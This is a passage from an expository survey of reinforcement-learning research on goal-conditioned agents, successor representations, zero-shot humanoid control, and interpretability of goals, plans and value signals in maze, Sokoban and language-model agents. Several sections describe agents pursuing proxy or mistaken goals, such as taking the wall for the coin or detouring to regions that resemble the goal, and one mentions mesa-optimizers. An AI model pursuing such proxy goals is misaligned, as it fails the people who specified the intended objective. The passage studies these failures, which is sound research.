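A world value function separates the reward an agent loses on the way to a goal from the reward for being there, while an ordinary value function combines them. The proofs require that every action has a predictable result and that tasks differ only in the rewards for ending an episode. In a grid of four rooms, the agent learned its task from less experience than an ordinary Q-learner, even though it was learning to reach every cell. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest that trying to reach many goals made it explore better.

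### Value as visits multiplied by reward

A single goal state can't express every task. A trainer may want a robot to reach a door while keeping off the grass, for example, which involves rewards in many states. The *successor representation* copes with this by predicting where the agent will go, separately from what each place is worth. For each state x, it stores the number of times the agent can expect to enter x after leaving s, with later visits discounted:

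M(s, x) = P(s₁ = x) + γ P(s₂ = x) + γ² P(s₃ = x) + …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent enters next under its current policy. If r(x) is the reward for entering x, the value of s is

V(s) = E( r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + γ² r(s₃) + … )

Every visit to x contributes r(x) to this sum, discounted according to when it happens. Collecting the terms for each state gives

V(s) = Σₓ M(s, x) r(x)

In words, value is expected future visits multiplied by reward. For an agent that starts from s2 in the corridor, the expected visits at γ = 0.9 are:

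| Policy | Top | s1 | s2 | s3 | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Coin-flip | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

With a reward of 1 at the bottom, these rows give the familiar values of 0.9 and 0.38. If the trainer moves the reward to the top, the same rows give 0 and 0.38, and the agent doesn't have to walk the corridor again. The agent can learn the visits by temporal-difference learning, counting 1 for each arrival in x and adding the discounted prediction from the next state. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) points out that this represents the future of a state without generating imaginary sequences of states.

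However, the predictions apply only to the policy they were made for. The always-down row shows that s2 has become worthless to an agent that keeps going down, but it doesn't show that going up twice would collect the reward. To find the best policy for a new reward, an agent also needs predictions for other policies.

A table also fails in a continuous world, where an agent almost never enters exactly the same state twice. The *successor measure* therefore assigns to each region of states the discounted time that the agent can expect to spend there.

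### From a reward function to a policy

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, propose learning successor measures for a whole family of policies at once. Each policy has a *task vector* z, a list of perhaps a hundred numbers. Two networks produce lists of the same length. The backward network B(x) describes a state by the ways of reaching it, and the forward network F(s, a, z) describes the future that follows from taking action a in state s and then acting on task z. Training adjusts the networks until

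M(s, a, x) ≈ ( F(s, a, z) · B(x) ) ρ(x)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. ρ(x) is state x's share of the training data. The policy for z always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. This training doesn't use rewards.

When a reward function arrives, the agent turns it into a task vector by averaging r(x) B(x) over the states in its training data:

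z = Σₓ ρ(x) r(x) B(x)

Multiplying both sides of the formula for M by r(x) and summing over all states shows why this works. The left side becomes the action value Q(s, a), and the right side becomes F(s, a, z) · z. The scores the policy uses to pick actions are therefore its own true action values for the new reward. A policy that always takes the best action according to its own action values satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, so no other policy does better.

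In the corridor, two numbers are enough if only the end cells can carry a reward. Suppose all five cells are equally common in the data, and that B is (5, 0) for the top cell, (0, 5) for the bottom cell and (0, 0) for the others. The task vector is then simply the pair of rewards, and F contains the discounted visits to the two ends. For an agent in s2:

| Reward at top, bottom | z | F for up | F for down | Score for up | Score for down |
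|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.73) | (0, 0.90) | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 2, 1 | (2, 1) | (0.90, 0) | (0.73, 0) | 1.80 | 1.46 |

The agent goes down for the first reward function and up for the second. F needs z as an input because where a step eventually leads depends on the task. In the second row, even a step down leads to the top in the end, because an agent with this task turns round and walks back up.

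### What a short vector leaves out

Suppose the trainer also gives a reward of 3 for every entry into s2. Moving in and out of s2 forever would be worth about 14, far more than going to either end. But B is (0, 0) for s2, so the task vector doesn't change, and the agent walks to the top as before. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that their method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as 0. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) similarly describes successor features, a closely related method in which the agent projects the reward onto the features it has learned and then follows the best policy for the projection. The agent can pursue the projected goal competently and show no sign that part of the original is missing.

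A longer vector loses less information about the reward. Touati and Ollivier found that a vector of about 100 numbers was enough for navigation. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026), Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach prove that representing every reward exactly takes at least as many numbers as there are combinations of state and action, which is infinitely many in a continuous world. With fewer numbers, the error in the predicted action values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. Touati and Ollivier's guarantee weakens in proportion to the error in the predicted visits, and a short vector makes some of that error unavoidable.

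Zheng and colleagues also point out that training is circular, because F determines the policy and the policy determines the visits that F has to predict. The usual proof that learning converges therefore doesn't apply. Their simpler version predicts visits only for the policy that collected the data, then takes the best action according to those predictions. It isn't guaranteed to find an optimal policy, but it did 24% better on average across ten simulated control problems.

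Most methods train the agent on practice tasks whose vectors point in random directions. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, show that in a space of many dimensions, most of these directions have little relation to anything the agent's body can do. All policies then earn nearly the same return, so the agent can't use return to tell good policies from bad. Taking task vectors from recorded behaviour rather than at random improved performance on new rewards by an average of 20%.

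### Humanoids that accept new rewards

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) applied the forward-backward method to a simulated human body with 69 controls. The agent, Meta Motivo, also learned to produce movements like those in 29 hours of motion-capture recordings. On 45 reward functions for various movements and postures, it earned on average 61% of what a standard model-free agent earned after training from scratch on each one. Meta Motivo did this without further training. A larger version reached 72%.

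Meta Motivo needed about 12 seconds per task, mostly to compute the new reward for stored states and average the results into a task vector. A planner with an exact model earned about 18% more reward but took at least 30 minutes per 300-step episode.

Fifty people also watched clips of Meta Motivo and the retrained agents. They judged that both solved the reward tasks about equally often, and found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases. The retrained agents had scored higher by moving in unnatural-looking ways that the reward permitted.

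Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, applied the approach to a physical robot, the Unitree G1. One network accepted rewards, target poses and recorded motions, each converted into a task vector. For a target pose, the vector is B of that pose. When the researchers dragged the robot to the ground while its task was to stand with its arms out, it got up and returned to the pose. This recovery is good evidence of a goal, since the robot had to reach the same outcome from a very different starting point. When they gave it a pose that its body couldn't adopt, it took a similar, natural pose instead.

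The conversion from reward to vector is less dependable. Li and colleagues computed each vector from a random sample of stored states, so the same reward could give the policy different vectors. One reward for raising the arms produced a variety of acceptable behaviours, but in a simulated locomotion task, a few of the vectors led to very poor performance. A task vector also depends on the dynamics the agent trained on, and forward-backward agents can fail when these change.

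### When resembling the goal is the reward

An agent may be given the right goal and still pursue something that only resembles that goal in the agent's own representation. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports this in *single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning*, a method that gives the agent one goal state and no rewards. The critic learns two *embeddings*, lists of numbers that act as positions in an abstract space. One, φ(s, a), represents taking action a in state s, and the other, ψ(x), represents a state x that the agent might reach later. Training moves φ(s, a) towards the embeddings of states that followed the action and away from the embeddings of unrelated states. The actor is then trained to choose actions for which φ(s, a) · ψ(g) is high, where g is the goal.

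The agent explores efficiently even before it has ever reached the goal, when the critic has no data about how to get there. To explain this, Bastankhah and colleagues assume that training makes φ(s, a) the average embedding of the states that follow. Then φ(s, a) · ψ(g) is the average similarity between those future states and the goal. The actor therefore behaves as if every state x gave a reward of ψ(x) · ψ(g). This has the same form as the successor formula, with similarity to the goal in place of r(x).

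At first, all embeddings are nearly the same, so every state resembles the goal. But a feature that all states share doesn't help the critic tell them apart, so training removes it from the states the agent visits. Suppose two rooms start with a similarity to the goal of 0.9. After the agent visits the left room several times without finding the goal, that room's similarity might fall to 0.2, while the unexplored right room stays at 0.9, so the agent now favors it. Once the agent finds the goal, the states on its path become more similar to the goal, and the agent keeps using that path.

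Bastankhah and colleagues observed both phases in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, using a version of the method without neural networks. Before the first success, the states the agent visited most often became less similar to the goal, and afterwards they became more similar. When the researchers replaced the embeddings with a table that stored each similarity separately, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. Exploration therefore seems to depend on forcing many states to share a few dimensions.

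To test whether similarity guides behaviour, they moved the agent closer to the goal partway through training. It went to the nearest region that resembled the goal in its representation, even when there was a shorter path to the goal. They then gave a patch of one room the same embedding as the goal. The agent often visited the patch, and even in runs where it reached the real goal, it frequently detoured there first. When they gave all the states in a room the opposite embedding, the agent avoided the room and found another route.

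These interventions are stronger evidence than behaviour alone, because the researchers changed only the representation and could predict the result. They also show that the goal input got its meaning only from the learned embeddings. In ordinary training, an agent that visits a place it has mistaken for the goal tends to learn that the two are less similar, but this correction comes too late if a single visit does damage. The experiments used small mazes and puzzles, so it is not yet known how strongly places that resemble the goal attract larger agents.

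### Targets that the agent can't reach

Some planners generate their own goal inputs. They propose a future state as a target, estimate the value of reaching it, and pass it to a lower-level policy as a subgoal. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the target cannot be reached.

According to Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, most planning agents trust the targets they generate without checking them. A generator may propose an impossible target, such as a scene with no agent in it, or a real state that the agent can no longer reach. In one test game, for example, an agent crosses a field of lava to collect a sword and a shield, then fights a monster. It needs both items to win and can't drop either, so once it has the sword, it can't reach a state in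 which it has only the shield. In one planner, about 3% of generated targets were impossible and 5% were currently unreachable. If such a target has a high estimated value, the planner may choose it over every realistic option.

Relabelling can make this worse. Its usual form pairs each state with states that the agent reached later in the same episode, so the training data contains no unreachable targets. Some representations can't even express that an action is irreversible. *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Steccanella and Jonsson, 2022) embeds states so that the distance between two of them approximates the smallest number of actions from one to the other, in whichever direction is shorter. If picking up a sword takes one action, putting it down again also appears to take one.

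Zhao and colleagues add an evaluator that estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a target g from state s:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

The step count is 0 once the agent reaches the target and infinite if the episode ends elsewhere. The estimates settle near the true distance for a reachable target but keep growing for an unreachable one, because no step brings the agent closer and each update adds 1. The evaluator predicts a probability for each possible number of steps, so a planner can also use it to check whether a target is reachable within a given time. For example, a planner that looks one step ahead can reject any predicted next state that the agent is unlikely to reach in exactly one step.

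The evaluator learns from pairs of states and targets. Half of the targets come from the same episode as the state, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the generator. If the agent took the shield first in an old episode and the sword first in a new one, the evaluator learns from pairs across the two episodes that some real states are now out of reach. It learns about impossible states from the generator's targets.

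Zhao and colleagues attached the evaluator to two planners that use subgoals. Both planners chose fewer unreachable targets and did better on unfamiliar levels. The evaluator also helped a third agent, which learns values from imagined steps, by discarding steps that couldn't happen. The experiments used small grid worlds where the researchers could compute the true distances. The evaluator checks only whether the agent can reach a target, so it would accept an unwanted target if the agent could reach it.

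### Does the agent pursue what its designers put in?

Training on varied goals strongly favors networks that use their goal input. If the same state calls for different actions under different goals, an agent that ignores the input will receive less reward. An agent trained on only one goal can ignore the input without losing reward, so changing the input may not affect its behavior.

Training on many goals doesn't teach an agent to distinguish features that always occur together. Suppose the designers of CoinRun had added a goal input and set it to "coin", with every coin still next to the end wall. Each successful run would also end at the wall, and relabelling would only produce more examples in which the coin and the wall appear together. The agent could learn that "coin" means the wall, and would then pursue the wrong goal even though its input was correct.

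A goal can also be correct but incomplete. For the robot arm, the goal was a position for a box, and pushing the box to within 7 centimetres of it counted as success. The goal didn't cover other objects the arm might knock over on the way. The humanoid agents compensate for such gaps with other objectives. BFM-Zero's actor learns to maximize the score for its task vector, a score for human-like movement, and a score that penalizes unsafe joint positions. These additions probably make the robot safer, but they mean that the task vector doesn't contain everything the robot is trained to do.

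An agent's final goal is hardest to identify from the input when a planner chooses its own subgoals. The target in the input may be a cell beside the sword, chosen only because the sword helps the agent defeat the monster. Taking that target for the final goal would again mistake a means for an end. Identifying the final goal requires looking at how the planner chose the target.

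## Finding goals and plans inside trained networks

Most trained agents have no goal input. If such an agent represents a goal, it does so in its network's *activations*, the numbers the network computes between receiving an observation and choosing an action. Researchers have searched these activations for goals, plans and values in agents that solve mazes, push boxes and forage for food, and more recently in language models. The hard part is showing that an agent acts on what they find, because a network can contain much information that never affects its behaviour.

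### Four ways to look inside

The weakest evidence comes from *attribution*, which measures how strongly each part of the input, or each unit in the network, affects an output. The result is often a heat map laid over the observation. A bright patch shows that part of the observation affects the output, but not what the network uses it for. Langosco and colleagues applied attribution to the CoinRun critic. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) avoided attribution heat maps in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* because interpreting them can be subjective.

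Attribution is more useful for deciding where to intervene. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used it to find about 100 neurons that were enough to control whether a language model made its verbs agree with their subjects. In another task, the model had to identify a city's state and then that state's capital. Small groups of neurons encoded the intermediate steps, and steering them changed the answer.

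A *linear probe* tests whether a network's activations contain a particular piece of information. A researcher records activations in many situations, labels each situation with the fact of interest, such as where the cheese is, and fits a weighted sum of the activations to predict the label. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one might compute the answer from other information in the activations. Even when a simple probe succeeds, the agent may not use the information.

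*Activation patching*, or resampling, tests whether a network uses the information its activations encode. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as replacing part of a network's activity in one run with activity from another, at any scale from a single neuron to a whole layer. If some activations encode only the location of the cheese, replacing them with activations from another maze should change the agent's behaviour when the cheese is in a different place in that maze, but not when it is in the same place.

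Probing and patching can lead to different conclusions. In *STAGE* (2026), a probe could read task information from the activations of OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from images and written instructions. The researchers then inserted activations from a prompt with a different target into a run with the original prompt. The robot's action moved towards the action for the new target in only 37 of 100 swaps, and on average the patched actions were slightly further from that action than the original ones. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the robot acts on the task information, though this preliminary check of one layer doesn't prove that the robot ignores it.

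The most demanding test is a *direct edit*, in which the researcher writes new activations by hand and predicts what the agent will do. The researcher must understand how the network encodes a goal well enough to specify a new one. This test also most closely matches the third criterion for an explicit goal, that changing the goal should make the agent pursue the new outcome competently.

### Cheese in eleven channels

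*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) applied these tests to one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese always near the top right corner. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer repeats the same small computation at every position in an image, so its output is a stack of grids, called *channels*, each of which works as a rough map of the maze. About halfway through the network, there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, for a total of 32,768. Mini and colleagues looked at these maps and found 11 channels that were most active wherever the cheese was.

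They then resampled all 11 channels in 200 mazes and checked the agent's preferred move at the *decision square*, where the path to the cheese and the path to the top right corner separate. The preferred move changed in 40% of cases when the new activations came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly by carrying the cheese's location, though the 11% suggests that they carry other information too. The 40% figure probably understates their influence, because a new cheese location doesn't always call for a different move at that square.

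Mini and colleagues edited the network directly by setting a single activation in one of these channels to a large positive value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They then removed the cheese, targeted each square of the maze in turn, and calculated the probability that the agent would walk straight there from its starting position. To compare near and distant squares, they converted this to an average probability per step (a geometric mean). In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one activation and 0.695 when they edited one in each of the 11 channels. At those rates, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move 1.3% or 2.6% of the time. Not all of this is due to the edit, since the agent already tended to pass through squares on the way to the top right corner. Squares far from that route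 were harder to target.

Putting real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than either edit did. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they didn't find. Its representation of the goal is *redundant*, meaning that several components do the same job. Disabling the 11 channels therefore might not stop the agent from seeking cheese.

Mini and colleagues also edited whole patterns of activations. They ran the network on a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference between the two sets of activations a *cheese vector*. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square, and the agent often behaved as if it couldn't see the cheese. Adding the vector did not have the opposite effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner made the agent more likely to go there,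 but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to go. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects.

Whether the unedited agent goes for the cheese or the corner depends partly on the maze. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances, including the one from the decision square to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese mattered even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps. It would not matter to an agent that only compared route lengths, so the cheese seems to trigger pursuit by being visibly close. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. These statistics alone would also fit a single preference that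 weighs both places against distance. The two vectors favour separate goals, since one tendency could be weakened and the other strengthened independently.

The network partly meets the three criteria for an explicit goal. The 11 channels have a location and represent an outcome, and editing them redirects the agent to some places but not others. The edits tested many targets, but the agent always started in the bottom left corner.

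Researchers have since used activation edits to control robots. *Latent Activation Editing* (2025) edited the activations of trained policies to make groups of robots navigate more safely. The edits had to preserve activations that describe a robot's own motion, or the robot would attempt movements it could not physically make. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026), a second, smaller policy learns which edits to make. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once, and probes select the features related to behaviour. The smaller policy then scales or shifts these features at every step. This method is practical for steering robots, but it reveals less about goals than the maze edits do, because the smaller policy learns whatever edits earn reward, whether or not the features represent an outcome.

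### Reading plans in Sokoban

Researchers may know an agent's goal without knowing whether it has planned how to reach it. Sokoban is a good test of planning. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid and can't pull them, so one push made without looking ahead can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush and colleagues studied a model-free agent that plays Sokoban well and solves more levels if it has extra time to compute before its first move. Its network has three recurrent layers, which carry activations from one step to the next, and it runs all three layers three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels that line up with the squares of the board. Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. This definition doesn't require a separate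 world model.

They trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction is one of four directions or "never", so a probe given only the 32 activations at one square needs just 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, so the network had already computed most of what was needed to predict its own future moves. Adding the activations of the eight surrounding squares barely helped, which suggests that the network stores its plan square by square.

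When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network began with a short route that turned out to be blocked and then switched to a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate with each extra round of computation.

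To test whether the agent follows these plans, they built levels with a short and a long route and tried to make it take the long one. A probe has a direction in the space of activations for each of its answers. They added the direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a direction of movement to one square to point the agent or box down the long route. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with randomly chosen directions of similar size. The table gives success rates in percent:

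| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random edits often succeeded too, and their success rates varied widely. Without comparing against them, a method that redirected the agent in 30% of levels might look like a partial success. The edits based on probes did much better, and Bush and colleagues give examples in which the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour. The agent still pushed the boxes to the targets, so the experiment changed its plan but not its goal.

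The agent's plans became readable during training at about the time the agent began to benefit from extra computation. Further experiments gave evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man. It is not yet known whether agents in general learn to plan.

### How the network builds and prunes a plan

Probes show that a plan exists but not how the network makes it. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the weights of a network with the same design and identified 59 of its 96 channels as *path channels*. A high activation at a given square in a "box right" channel, for example, means the agent will push a box right from that square. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps, while others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions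 at different times.

The network builds a plan with *kernels*, small grids of weights that it applies at every square:

1. The first kernels mark a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading up to each target.
2. Extension kernels lengthen these fragments by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They mostly continue in a straight line, but weaker kernels allow turns.
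3. Targets and obstacles contribute negative activations, which stop the path from growing through them.
4. If a path reaches a dead end, the negative activation spreads back along it and weakens it until another branch can take over.
5. Where several directions compete at the same square, the strongest suppresses the others.

In one level, the path growing back from the target turned right and ran into a wall. Negative activation spread back to an earlier fork, and the path took the other branch and connected with the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the activations at the wall positive, the plan went straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, they applied the same edit wherever a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative activation. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but in only 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative activations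 also have other uses.

The extension kernels encode how a box moves when the agent pushes it, so they partly function as a world model. The network learned them through model-free training rather than having them built in.

Taufeeque and colleagues then tested whether the plan is stored in the path channels. At each step, they replaced the activations in a group of channels with those the network would have computed from the previous observation alone, starting with an empty memory. This removes anything the channels have stored over many steps but preserves their short-term computations. Replacing activations in the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also tested a random 37 of them, which still reduced the share by 41.3%. Most of the long-term plan is therefore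 in the path channels, though the others matter somewhat.

In another test, they edited channels to make the agent choose a different next move, using 10,000 moves from ordinary play:

| What they edited | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next move to the output | 99.7 |
| Channels that pick out the next move at the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 |
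| Directions from an earlier probe for box movement | 82.5 |
| Directions from an earlier probe for agent movement | 20.7 |

The first two rows are the least informative about planning, because those channels hold a decision the network has already made. The 86.3% for box movement is better evidence, since those channels also represent pushes many steps away. The agent-movement channels scored lower because they affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves of both kinds. Bush and colleagues used a harder test than changing one move, since they made the agent complete a whole level by another route.

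Taufeeque and colleagues also used their account to repair a failure. The network had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares and failed on versions of a zigzag level larger than 15 by 15. The activations along a path faded as it grew, so long paths never connected. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let the network solve the zigzag at sizes up to 25 by 25. On a different level of 40 by 40 squares, multiplying them by 1.4 made the plan get stuck in a loop.

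Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar channels and kernels. But Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 of the channels, or explain when the agent switches from one box to another or why a slight change to an obstacle sometimes changes the plan.

### Remembering where the food is

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied model-free agents that, unlike a Sokoban player, can't see the whole environment. Each agent sees a 9-by-11 window of a 96-by-96-square arena. The agents have to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when they are tired, and avoid predators. Eating temporarily depletes the local food supply, so an agent has to move on and come back later. Reward depends on keeping health, food, drink and energy above half.

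In a new arena, the agents first walked outwards in widening loops, then began returning directly to places with food. They preferred places where they had eaten less often and avoided those where they had met more predators. The researchers froze the network's weights during these tests, so the agents had to store the new layout in the activations of a recurrent layer. Agents without such a layer did considerably worse.

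*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* calls this behaviour "planning-like" and stresses that it arose without an explicit world model. The cautious wording is appropriate because returning to a remembered place requires memory and a sense of direction, but not necessarily comparing the consequences of several routes. The evidence for planning is stronger in Sokoban, where researchers edited the agent's plan and the agent followed the new one. Some of the foraging agents were also trained to predict their own position. Without this additional objective, agents did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones.

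### A target, a plan or a value

Knowing an agent's future moves doesn't reveal why it chose them. The Sokoban network has eight channels that respond mainly to target squares and represent where the targets are. Its path channels represent a plan for getting boxes there. A value would differ from both because it estimates how much reward a plan will bring.

Taufeeque and colleagues argued in 2025 that the path channels also act as a value function. In the full title of that version, they report finding "a transition model and value function". They argue that activation strength determines which plan survives, and that negative information about a dead end spreads back along a path, much as temporal-difference learning passes value from one state to the previous one.

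But the path activations don't track the reward the network trained on. Each step in the game reduces the reward by 0.1, so six extra pushes should lower a route's value by at least 0.6. Taufeeque and colleagues set up a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and started the network with both plans complete except for their last two squares. It chose the longer route. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter. The network favours whichever plan connects first, or the one with the stronger activation if both connect at the same time. In normal play, a short route usually connects first because plans grow one square at a time, so the agent appears to be trying to save steps.

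The network also has an ordinary critic, which Taufeeque and colleagues suspect works by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network computes its value estimate from its plan, whereas TD-MPC2 and the delivery robot use value estimates to choose plans.

The final version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque et al., 2026), does not mention a value function in its title or abstract. It claims that the network has path channels, part of a transition model and a form of backtracking. This narrower description fits the evidence better, because the path activations rank plans, which is one thing a value function does, but don't estimate reward. The 2025 version also presents the network as a real example of a mesa-optimizer. There is good evidence that the network runs its own search, but it is less clear that the search has an objective beyond connecting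 boxes to targets. The kernels connect boxes to targets without representing that objective separately.

### Value neurons in language models

Researchers can also look for learned values in language models. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) treat a model as an agent when it solves a problem in writing. The state is the question together with everything the model has written so far, and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value of a state is then the probability that the model will answer correctly from that point.

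Xu and colleagues used temporal-difference learning to train a probe, here a small two-layer network, to predict this value from one layer's activations. They then removed the inputs to which the probe gave the least weight. Its predictions hardly got worse when less than 1% of the inputs remained. They call the remaining inputs *value neurons*, by analogy with brain cells, though each is one number in the layer's output.

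The predictions are only moderately accurate. Xu and colleagues measured how often a question the model would answer correctly scored higher than one it would get wrong, so guessing would give 0.5. Before the models wrote anything, the value neurons averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions, even with the number of neurons that gave the best result. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model it predicted better than the value neurons on both sets. After a model finished its answer, the value neurons mostly scored above 0.8.

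A second probe predicts how much each paragraph changes the chance of success. To measure the true change, Xu and colleagues had the model complete the solution several times from each paragraph break. If 3 of 10 attempts succeed before a paragraph and 8 of 10 succeed after it, the temporal-difference error is about 0.5. They again found that a few neurons were enough, and named them *dopamine neurons* after the brain cells that signal prediction errors. In their examples, one such neuron's activity peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. The overall relationship is weak, however, with the correlation between predicted and measured errors in one model averaging 0.28 across layers, counting only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3. Using the probe to choose the best of four candidates for each new paragraph still gave an average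 accuracy of 72.3% on a mathematics test across three models, compared with 66.1% for a random choice.

To find out whether the model needs its value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in one early layer of a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Test | Type | Unchanged model (%) | Value neurons set to zero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2 | 37.0 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0 | 52.8 |
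| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2 | 66.2 |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2 | 24.2 |

Setting these neurons to zero in one layer at a time reduced accuracy on MATH500 to an average of 20.3% across four layers. Accuracy was 74.6% when the same number of random neurons were set to zero, and 65.8% with the most damaging of the other selection methods tested. The damage is therefore specific to these neurons, and it affects reasoning much more than recall.

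This doesn't show that the neurons matter because they represent value. Reasoning tests require long answers in which errors can accumulate, so they may be more sensitive to any disruption in an early layer. Some activations in a language model are also far larger than the rest, and setting them to zero can do damage whatever they represent. Xu and colleagues tried several controls for this, and none reduced accuracy nearly as much, but they still list the overlap with large activations as unresolved. They call the interventions preliminary and don't know whether a probe trained on a different set of generated answers would select the same neurons.

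Under the three criteria for an explicit goal, a change that only makes an agent perform worse is weak evidence that it has one. A better test would raise the apparent value of a poor line of reasoning and check whether the model follows it. Xu and colleagues suggest steering the neurons in this way as a next step. Even this would test only whether the model uses an estimate of its own success, not whether success is its goal.

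Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning gives another reason for caution. Xu and colleagues selected the top 1% of value neurons in a base model and in two versions of it further trained with reward. Each trained version shared roughly 44% of its selected neurons with the base model, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Much of what the probe detects was therefore present before the reward training that supposedly gives the signal its purpose. The signal may be closer to an estimate of how well work on a problem is going than to a goal. As with the CoinRun critic, a value estimate can be readable without determining the next action.

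## How much of the world an agent's values and policy encode

When an outcome stops being rewarding or a route is blocked, an agent has to work out again where its options lead. It can use only what it has learned about the consequences of its actions, which may be very little. An agent can choose well for one reward while being mistaken about most of its environment, but it has to know much more to reach many different goals.

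### Models that only have to get the values right

A planner uses its world model to compute values. A model that gives the right values is therefore good enough for planning, whatever else it gets wrong. This idea is called *value equivalence*, and Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, make it precise. For a chosen set of policies Π, a model is *proper value equivalent* to the environment if

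Ṽ_π(s) = V_π(s) for every state s and every policy π in Π

Here V_π is the value function of policy π in the environment, and Ṽ_π is its value function in the model.

An older version of the definition compares single steps. It requires the model to give the right average of r + γ f(s′) for every f in a set of functions that assign a number to each state. Suppose a step leads with equal probability to a room worth 10 or a room worth 0. A model that always predicts a third room, worth 5, gives the right average, although the step never leads there. If the set includes every possible f, only the true dynamics satisfy the definition. Proper value equivalence is looser because it uses only each policy's own value function, so several models can satisfy it even when Π contains every policy.

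Grimm and colleagues sampled one such model for a grid of four rooms. It included many diagonal moves that are impossible in the real grid, yet every policy had the same value in both. They also proved that the best policy in such a model is the best in the environment if Π contains all deterministic policies. If one is missing, the guarantee fails, because that policy might be the only optimal one.

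The guarantee also covers only one reward function. Suppose each state consists of a location and a floor colour, and values depend only on the location. Grimm and colleagues show that the model can then give the colour any dynamics without affecting planning.

This can matter later. Imagine that the delivery robot's route crosses a floor panel that alternates between grey and red at every step. In training the colour makes no difference, so a value-equivalent model may predict that the panel never changes. Then someone electrifies the panel whenever it is red, and stepping on it costs 5. The trainers correct the robot's reward model, so it now predicts −5 for a red panel. The panel is grey at the moment, and the customer's door, still worth 9, is one step beyond it:

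| Plan | Score in the robot's model | True score |
|---|---|---|
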